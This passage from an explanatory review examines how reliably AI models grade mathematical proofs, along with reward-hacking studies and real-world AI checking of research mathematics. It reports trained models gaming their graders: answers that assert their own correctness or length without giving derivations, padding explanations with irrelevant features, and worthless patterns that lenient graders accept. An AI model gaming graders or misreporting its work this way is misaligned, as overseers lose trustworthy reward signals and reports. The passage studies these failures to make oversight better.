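*QED-Nano* offers a more direct comparison, because one model graded the proofs during training and another graded them afterwards. QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then trained on problems for which Gemini 3 Pro had written marking schemes. GPT-OSS-20B used these schemes to score each attempt from 0 to 7, and the score served as the reward.

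The table shows the test results as percentages. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two sets of proofs. The last column comes from problems with known final answers, so it doesn't depend on how a grader judges proofs.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Final-answer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

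In a representative training run, the reward and Gemini's test grades rose together. In the final model, reinforcement learning added nearly 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench. The 10-point gain on final-answer problems is a good sign that at least part of the improvement was real.

Gemini is not a fully independent check, because it wrote the marking schemes used in training and the researchers tested candidate graders partly by their agreement with it. On those tests, the relative grades of GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini differed by about 1.2 points on average. A flaw that both models overlook would raise both the reward and the test grade.

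A human evaluator therefore read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems and found no clear evidence of reward hacking, although Gemini was sometimes too generous. The largest disagreement was on problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, a geometry problem, where Gemini gave a proof 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof came from a version of QED-Nano that repeatedly checks and revises its work. It relied on long coordinate calculations, used the letter D for both a point and a number, got a key formula wrong and skipped major steps.

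The researchers do not see this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried the same approach. But training against a grader favours errors that are hard to see, even if nobody intends it, and long calculations can easily hide them. The evaluator noted that QED-Nano has a strong tendency to use calculation in geometry, but nobody has tested whether training against a grader strengthened this tendency. The evaluator also relied on Gemini's assessment to accept another long coordinate proof because it was so complicated, so the human check was not always independent.

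In a third proof, the self-checking version took the first derivative of a function, called it the second derivative, and wrongly concluded that the function was convex. Its checks missed the error, and the evaluator gave the proof a score of 0.

### Weak and strong graders on medical and science questions

The clearest measurements of reward hacking come from outside mathematics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, and a training grader decided which ones an answer met. They used a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but did not influence the training.

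The researchers compared the model's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion counted as newly credited if the training grader had rejected it at the previous checkpoint and now accepted it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Training grader | Questions | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
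|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise in the error rate among newly credited criteria is more informative than its level. The rate is high from the start because the grader judged many of these criteria inconsistently. But inconsistency alone would not explain why the rate rose under the weak grader and stayed flat under the strong one.

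With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the smaller model did.

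The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely mentioned the right topic. This suggests that a better grader of the same type makes the same kinds of errors less often.

A second problem remained even with the strong grader. When the panel of three models used the criteria to compare medical answers, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the criteria, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It judged the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised false or irrelevant material. No humans judged these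 comparisons, and each setup had only one training run.

Marking schemes for proofs could have the same weakness, since listing the steps of a good proof is easier than listing every way a proof can go wrong. QED-Nano's schemes did include point deductions and mistakes that earn no credit, but they covered only the errors that Gemini had predicted.

### Answers that claim to be correct

Mahmoud and colleagues' model earned undeserved credit for incomplete content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a model answering science questions can also learn to earn credit by vouching for its own answers. They compared two ways to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning. In the usual way, the small model imitates whole answers written by a larger model that has seen the marking criteria. In their own method, on-policy distillation (OPD), the small model writes an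 answer and learns from the larger model's predictions for each next word. They then trained both versions by reinforcement learning, using scores from Qwen3-32B.

After 600 training steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the answers from the version that had imitated whole answers for mentioning the marking criteria or asserting their own correctness, structure or length. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, this version described the derivation without giving it, and wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and met the criteria. Qwen3-32B gave this answer full marks, while the other version's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.65 out of 1.

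Wang and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score of all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, a far bigger change than the fixed persuasive sentences in Hwang and colleagues' experiment typically produced.

The behaviour probably began in the imitation stage. The larger model had been told to maximise its score, and some of its answers may have contained claims of this kind, which reinforcement learning then made more common. In another run, where the larger model had no such instruction, the small model instead learned to write outlines with lines such as "Provide a quantitative example". Its score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 on regrading.

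With on-policy distillation, the search flagged 1.7% of the answers, and regrading them lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889. That small drop proves little, because the other 98.3% kept their original scores. The method seems to avoid this exploit, but the test would not detect a different one.

These answers were not proofs, and a good proof grader would presumably notice a missing derivation. But some of the weaker graders on Trojan-Bench gave points when a proof merely named the right theorem. A model trained against such a grader could learn to state steps without proving them.

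### Predicting which errors a model will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can predict exploitation before training starts. Their graders compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and some accepted worthless responses such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern of this kind, they calculated its exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

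$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{share of responses with the pattern} \times \text{false acceptance rate}$$

The model wrote 256 responses per step. If a pattern appears in 4% of them and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 6. If the grader accepts a pattern 90% of the time but the model writes it in only 0.3% of responses, its exposure is about 0.7.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never wrote these patterns on its own, so the researchers planted 14 of them in its earlier training data in varying amounts. They then did 36 training runs with seven graders. In 12 runs the model began to exploit a pattern, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of those 12 runs and was the most frequent in only two.

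The researchers recorded further predictions before ten more runs. Predictions based on exposure were right about which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs with just two planted patterns, and in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern. Exposure did not predict later changes. In several runs, a pattern that the grader accepted more often eventually replaced the first one, much as the unnoticed flaw does in the simplified calculation.

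A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. Of two related graders, one judged 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate grader accepted the worthless patterns more often.

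Exploitation occurred only on problems that the model rarely solved. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so a reward has more influence on training when few other responses earn one. A trick that the grader accepted had about 2.6 times as much influence on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

The experiment used planted patterns, one small model and problems with known answers, so it can only suggest what happens with proofs. Models already write many flawed proofs that look complete, without any being planted. If exposure matters for proofs too, a common flaw that the grader occasionally misses could be a bigger risk than a rare one that it always misses, at least early in training. Proof training also tends to use hard problems. QED-Nano, for example, removed the problems that the original model already did well on.

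### Why false acceptances and false rejections have different effects

When a grader wrongly accepts a flawed answer, the model learns to write more answers like it, which gives the grader more chances to repeat the mistake. Wrong rejections of sound answers become rarer during training, because the model writes fewer answers like the ones rejected. These rejections still weaken the training signal and may lead the model to abandon a valid method. For example, the o3-mini grader that marked students down for unfamiliar approaches could teach a model to avoid those approaches.

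Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when false acceptances make a model worse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) They assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

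$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted answers. The right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers overall.

Errors that the grader accepts contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. Part of the pressure towards errors therefore grows with that share, so errors can lead to more errors, and the starting share matters. In a simulation where errors began as 10% of the accepted answers, correctness rose with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

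Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with only those two correct. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that reward and correctness can diverge widely, but the researchers built the task to invite exploitation, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such divergence occurs.

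*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared generous and strict graders directly. The model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that decided the outcome. A program could calculate each explanation's true quality exactly. True quality was 0.731 before training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

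| Grader used in training | Grader's score late in training | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Generous: ignores irrelevant features | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Strict: one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |

The generous grader couldn't detect padding, so the model learned to cite up to eight or nine features, even in a case where three decided the outcome. Its explanations got worse while the grader gave them nearly perfect scores. The strict grader scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them in the right order, and the model learned about as much from it as from the exact grader.

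A strict grader could also damage the model. The grader with random errors on 15% of features scored too low on average, yet it did almost as much damage as the generous one because it often scored the worse of two explanations higher. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated that, for the same amount of misranking, generous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, the ratio was 3.2, but with a margin of error from 1.0 to 10.5. The generous grader did damage in all ten repeat runs, but much less than in the original ones, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

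They also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. When the grading of school mathematics contained random errors, false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. The results may differ because a model can't learn to trigger random errors. The case against generous graders therefore rests on systematic errors. Ma and colleagues' examples of false claims treated as mere gaps suggest that proof graders also make systematic errors.

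### Detecting exploitation during training

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't be sure of detecting exploitation from the records that training already produces. They compare two cases with the same grader and the same model. In one, every answer the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The rewards depend only on the grader's verdicts, so the model changes in the same way in both cases. The records are therefore also the same, and no program that reads only the records can tell the two cases apart.

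Mahmoud and colleagues nevertheless found a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the marking criteria in view, then measured how much less likely the same answers became when the criteria were removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In training with the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end.

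This doesn't contradict the proof, because the measure uses extra information, the model's own understanding of the criteria. The measure may therefore work less well for subtle errors in proofs, since a model that believes a false lemma would probably use that lemma whether or not it could see a marking scheme.

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to check whether some of the accepted answers are correct and adjust the training to make the errors they find less likely. On the digit task, checking about a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%, and checking all of them raised it to 97.2%. A program could easily supply the right digits for that task, but checking informal proofs would require experts or translation into a formal language. An expert who missed the same flaw as the grader would confirm the false acceptance.

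## AI checking of research mathematics in practice

Mathematicians now use AI graders to check new proofs and to search published papers for mistakes. The graders have found real errors that authors and referees had missed. It is much less clear how many errors they overlook, because nobody has graded these texts in advance, as experts do for a benchmark, and because users choose which papers to check and which results to report. Authors usually recognize a false alarm when they look into it, but a missed error stays unknown until someone else finds it, which can take years.

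### First Proof in February: no official grades

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but whose solutions they haven't yet published, so the solutions can't be in the training data. In February 2026 the organisers released ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. They had no formal grading process, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the answers. They soon found that some answers were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

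OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and at first believed the model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Six days after sharing the proofs, it announced in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that this one was incorrect, based on the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought five of the others had a high chance of being correct.

OpenAI's staff had passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. They do not report ChatGPT's assessment of the solution to problem 2, so the mistake may have been theirs, the grader's or both. Scientific American reported that experts were also questioning several credible-looking solutions from other teams almost as soon as they became public.

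Google's Aletheia, which checks and revises its own proofs, was more selective. InfoQ (2026) reports that experts judged its solutions to six problems publishable after minor revisions, and that it returned no solution to the other four. Five of seven experts accepted the solution to problem 8, and the other two wanted more detail. Google had run two versions of the system, and one produced a flawed proof for problem 7.

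### First Proof in June: two or three referees per proof

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees to grade 39 solutions from four systems. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or to be rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

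Minor and major revisions were the hardest ratings to tell apart. The organisers told referees to call a revision minor if a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not get a rating lower than minor revisions, however bad its citations were.

Reports of the best score differ because some answers fell right on the edge of "accept with minor revisions", as Howlett (2026) explains in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which gives the score as "six or seven" out of ten. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives it as six. The seven in the report by Abouzaid and colleagues is instead the number of problems that at least one of the four systems solved.

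A proof that passes under First Proof's standard could therefore contain a mathematical error. If an AI grader failed the proof because of that error, that would be a false rejection by First Proof's standard, even though QEDBench's experts would also have failed the proof.

The highest-scoring system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to write proofs and a "council" of models from three companies to vet and improve them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five of the ten problems. Vetting probably helped, but with so few problems the difference could also be chance. ChatGPT's run cost $117. ProofCouncil's cost $3,186, even without problem 6, where a technical fault left it with no answer.

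Failed ProofCouncil proofs can't all be counted as false acceptances by its council, because the rules required an answer to every problem. A system had to submit its best attempt even if its own checks had found a fault. On problem 2, the Princeton team's system described its own solution as only partial.

The referees' comments show what kinds of error survived. The solutions tended to give great detail on routine parts and little on the hardest steps, sometimes with no more justification than "standard arguments". On problem 3, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied on a false lemma, to which the referees constructed a counterexample. The system presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the result did not seem to appear in the sources it cited. A grader that judges a proof by its general level of detail would probably rate such solutions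 too highly, as ProofGrader did with competition proofs that looked complete.

Abouzaid and colleagues note many citation failures even though the three university systems tried to check their references. The checks still seem to have helped somewhat. According to the paper's table of referee comments, referees found wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in six of the 29 solutions from these systems, compared with six of the ten from ChatGPT alone. However, the referees may have paid less attention to citations in solutions they were rejecting anyway, and ChatGPT's solutions were not the weakest.

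### Testing AI graders on the February proofs

Once experts had examined the February proofs, researchers could use them to test graders. Sun (2026) collected 21 of them in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. Eleven were sound, nine by Aletheia and two by OpenAI's model. The other ten were flawed, including OpenAI's proof for problem 2 and a proof by Aletheia for problem 7.

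Sun's method makes the grader expand each step of a proof instead of asking it to look for mistakes:

1. The grader splits the proof into small steps and marks each one as open.
2. For each step, it writes a more detailed derivation. It lists which facts come from the proof itself, which come from outside literature and which are routine background.
3. It marks a step as verified only if the derivation is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source.
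4. It marks a step as flawed only if it can name a specific fault, such as a false statement, and then re-examines the fault to make sure that it isn't a quibble.
5. It accepts the proof if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it resumes work five times in a row without progress.

The table compares this method with three simpler ones. The figures are averages of three runs. The grader was marked wrong on a flawed proof if it accepted the proof or failed to locate a real fault, so the third column is an upper limit on false acceptances.

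| Method | Sound proofs rejected (of 11) | Errors on flawed proofs (of 10) | Correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 3.67 | 2 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's method | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Sun's new method judged no more proofs correctly than reading one sentence at a time did, although Sun concludes that it significantly outperforms all the others. It accepted one fewer flawed proof and rejected one more sound one. That may be preferable when accepting a flawed proof is the worse error, but the sample is too small to be sure that the difference is real. A grader that accepts 20% of flawed proofs would still reject all ten flawed proofs in the sample about one time in nine. The three runs of Sun's method gave identical verdicts, which shows that it is consistent but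 adds little evidence about how it would do on other proofs.

The three sound proofs that Sun's method rejected all relied on unstated conventions. One needed a certain group to be linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists in that field take this for granted, but the general definition does not guarantee it. When Sun gave the grader a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, it accepted the proof. The other two were proofs for problem 10, which the grader rejected on the grounds that a matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a division impossible. Experts assume that such matrices have positive diagonals. A referee from a neighbouring field might have raised the same objections.

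The elaborate method may not be necessary. Sun also asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" in each proof, and it handled all 21 cases correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen online discussions of the First Proof answers during training, which is plausible because the proofs and the experts' objections had been public for months. But the simple prompt may have worked without that exposure, and these 21 proofs can't show which explanation is right.

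### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company describes Lean versions of many of the proofs, a procedure for revising papers and advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results. The announcement does not mention any refereeing by mathematicians. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that a note with the files warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the amount of checking varied.

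OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Any checks OpenAI ran before the release had missed this error, which came to light in less than 24 hours. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a reference.

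Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this is not the collection's error rate, because few specialists can have read more than a handful of the papers closely in the first days. All three withdrawals came from a single error, which shows how a mistake can spread when papers build on each other.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers had none, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A paper with Lean code may still have a main result that Lean has not checked. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the blog's author suspects that the company published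 before some of the formal proofs were complete.

If the same proportion holds for the papers, about 39% of the 722 have code that at least states their main theorem. The same model wrote the other 61%, and its many formalised proofs suggest that it is often right. But a flawed proof can't be formalised as it stands, so the papers without complete formal proofs probably contain more than their share of errors. For example, if 2% of all 722 papers have a fatal error and none of these are among the 39%, the rate among the rest is 2%/0.61, or about 3.3%.

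The difference could be larger if OpenAI tried to formalise every paper and failed mainly where the argument was wrong, or smaller if the company ran out of time or Lean's library lacked the necessary definitions. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs as it obtains them, so being without one is not in itself evidence against a paper.

### Searching human papers for errors

AI graders can also check mathematicians' work. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) summarises a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The model then searched for counterexamples, specific cases in which a theorem is false. The table shows the most serious kind of problem reported in each paper.

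| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the first group, 64% of papers are flawed if the edge cases count as errors, and 36% if they don't. Sun's grader rejected sound proofs because of similar unstated assumptions, so a strict reader and a specialist could reasonably disagree about many of the edge cases.

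Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was "then verified and classified by severity", but does not say whether people or another model did this. The omission matters less for counterexamples than it would for proofs, because it is often easy to check that a theorem fails in a specific case. Deciding whether the failure affects a central claim takes more judgement.

The drop in major errors, from 39 papers to 2, is probably not due to chance. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 later papers would have had major errors. Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected the errors it found. He also suggests that newer papers contain more AI-written arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to find. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged some use of AI.

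If the rate fell because authors removed real errors, the literature has improved. The rate may also have fallen partly because the remaining errors are ones that AI models tend to miss, which makes the test less sensitive. If an author revises a paper until a model stops reporting errors, a second check with a similar model will find little, whether or not the paper is sound.

The search also misses errors in proofs of true theorems, because those theorems have no counterexamples. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes an apparent example from his own work. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check an article he had published in 2023, and it found that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain objects incorrectly. The theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier,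 so the model probably didn't invent it.

Castillo-Ramirez checked a few dozen published papers in this way. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. Some of the reports included counterexamples to published theorems. A grader whose reports were wrong a third of the time would still have a 13% chance of being right in all five cases.

Castillo-Ramirez points out that checking a reported error takes much less work than checking a whole paper. If a model claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof could take weeks. The user can benefit from such a report without trusting the grader, but has nothing comparable to check when the grader finds no errors. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

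Neither his trial nor the arXiv study measures false acceptance, which requires papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published scientific papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Across eight separate runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

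These results are from 2025, and current models are much stronger. The share of matches may also be low partly because a real error that nobody had reported before would presumably not have counted. Researchers have yet to run a comparable test of the 2026 models on published mathematics. Until they do, the 6% of arXiv papers with major errors is best read as a minimum, assuming the reported errors are real. If GPT-6.1 Sol found only half of the papers with such errors, the true share would be about 12%.

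### Asking several models

One response to missed errors is to ask more than one grader. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, writes that when a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated.

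Idrissi based his observation on his own work, not a measurement, but an example in Sun's study fits it. All three of the simpler methods repeatedly accepted Aletheia's flawed proof for problem 7. Aletheia, which comes from a different company and checks its own proofs, had presumably accepted it too. Sun attributes the failures to false specialist claims in a rigorous-looking argument, which models unfamiliar with the subject could not recognise as false.

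Idrissi worries most about errors surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics, such as when an AI-written argument adds a hypothesis without saying so or applies a theorem where its conditions don't hold. He argues that mathematicians should keep auditing AI systems even if they come to trust them, because a system may behave differently after an update, in another subject or on problems chosen in a new way.

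### What people still have to check

Human referees also miss errors, as the corrected and retracted papers show. A formal proof removes the need to rely on a referee for each step, but someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem, which can be a large task.

In 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem, and the Xena post says its writer has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The post considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the list would usually have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

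## What makes AI graders more reliable, and what it costs

Developers can make an AI grader more reliable by showing it a known solution, running it several times, having it compare proofs with each other, or splitting a proof into smaller pieces. A marking scheme helps most when proofs are scored on a scale, but new problems don't come with one. The methods that work on new problems take several times as much computing and don't catch flaws that the grader never notices. Formal proofs avoid this problem, but only for mathematics that someone has the resources to formalise.

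### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Results from two of the main tests seem to conflict on whether a grader needs to see a correct solution. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a reference solution made little difference, raising o3's accuracy from 83.1% to 85.9% but lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%. In ProofBench, o3 over-scored weak proofs by 1.7 points when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

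One reason is that the Open Proof Corpus test provided a reference solution but no marking scheme. Ma and colleagues tested the two aids separately on ProofBench. The table shows how far the grades were from the experts' on average, in points out of 7.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
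| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Most of the gain comes from the marking scheme. A reference solution alone reduced R1's error by only 0.1 points, and adding one to the marking scheme made every grader except o3 slightly less accurate.

The other reason is that the Open Proof Corpus grades proofs only as pass or fail. The aids mostly stop graders from giving a few points to worthless proofs, which would fail even with those points.

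The ProofBench figures also overstate the benefit of marking schemes, because the experts had graded with the same ones. Compared with the reference solution alone, the experts' scheme cut o3's error by 0.37 points, while a newly generated scheme cut it by only 0.13 to 0.17. More than half of the benefit therefore came from using the experts' conventions for awarding points.

How strictly a grader should apply the grading scheme depends on the model. Instructing the model to follow the scheme exactly lowered Gemini's average error from 1.34 to 1.23 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong model can map an unusual but valid argument onto the scheme, while a weaker one needs firmer guidance to avoid awarding undeserved points.

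For new, unsolved problems, graders have neither a known solution nor a marking scheme to work from. In ProofBench, Gemini wrote the marking schemes from known solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good marking scheme without a known solution as an open problem.

A grader without these aids has to rely on its own understanding of the problem. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found that graders struggled to judge whether answers to conversational questions were correct when they could not answer the questions themselves. A weak grader with good reference answers did better than a stronger one with model-written references. Similarly, o3 over-scored proofs more on the ProofBench problems it could not solve. A reader can sometimes spot a false step in a proof, though, without knowing how to prove the theorem.

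Having a model write the missing reference solution is therefore risky. Even in MT-Bench, a published set of questions for testing chatbots, many of the reference answers were wrong, according to Krumdick and colleagues. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the grader had learned in training. A grader with a flawed reference proof could fail in the same way, either by rejecting a sound argument that conflicts with the reference or by ignoring the reference.

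### Majority votes

The simplest way to make an AI grader more reliable without a reference solution is to have it grade the same proof several times. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a majority vote of five passes raised GPT-5's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7. Grading the 292 test proofs cost $118 with GPT-5, whose majority verdicts were right 90.8% of the time, and $3.79 with Qwen3-235B, an open model whose majority verdicts were right 84.6% of the time.

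Combining repeated grades also brings only small gains on graded scales. In ProofGrader, the median of five o3 runs had an average error of 0.93 points, compared with 0.98 for a single run. The main benefit was steadier grades. On Trojan-Bench, the most common of 16 grades had a kappa about 5% higher than a single grade. Ospanov and colleagues ran the models with little randomness, so the 16 grades were probably similar.

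Asking a grader to reconsider its own verdict helped even less. Ma and colleagues had models list a proof's errors and then grade it in a second step. The average grading error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 for the small model o4-mini but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3.

Majority votes do little to improve reliability because most passes miss the same subtle flaw. If a grader detects a flaw in 30% of its passes, a majority of five passes will detect it only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five will detect it 83% of the time.

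### Requiring every pass to find no error

An AI grader can check a proof several times and reject it as soon as any pass finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. It reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, because each extra pass might wrongly find an error in a sound proof.

As an invented example, suppose a grader always notices the flaw in half of the flawed proofs. In another 40%, it misses the flaw in 60% of its passes, and in the last 10% it never notices the flaw. Suppose it also rejects each sound proof 8% of the time, at random. If a proof must survive n passes without an objection, the two error rates are

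$$\text{false acceptance} = 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6^n, \qquad \text{false rejection} = 1 - 0.92^n$$

| Rule for accepting a proof | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One pass finds no error | 34% | 8% |
| Most of five passes find no error | 37% | 0.5% |
| All three passes find no error | 19% | 22% |
| All five passes find no error | 13% | 34% |
| All ten passes find no error | 10% | 57% |

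The majority vote accepts slightly more flawed proofs than a single pass, because the passes that miss a subtle flaw outvote those that notice it. Requiring all five passes to find no flaw removes most of the false acceptances but rejects a third of the sound proofs. After ten passes, nearly all the remaining false acceptances are proofs whose flaw the grader never notices. Further passes only reject more sound proofs. Using several models reduces the remaining false acceptances only if the models miss different errors, and earlier studies found that they often miss the same ones.

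If 300 of 1,000 proofs are sound, a single pass accepts 276 sound proofs and 238 flawed ones, so 46% of the accepted proofs are flawed. Requiring five clean passes reduces this to 32%, with 198 sound proofs and 92 flawed ones accepted. That rate is still far too high to trust an accepted proof without further checks.

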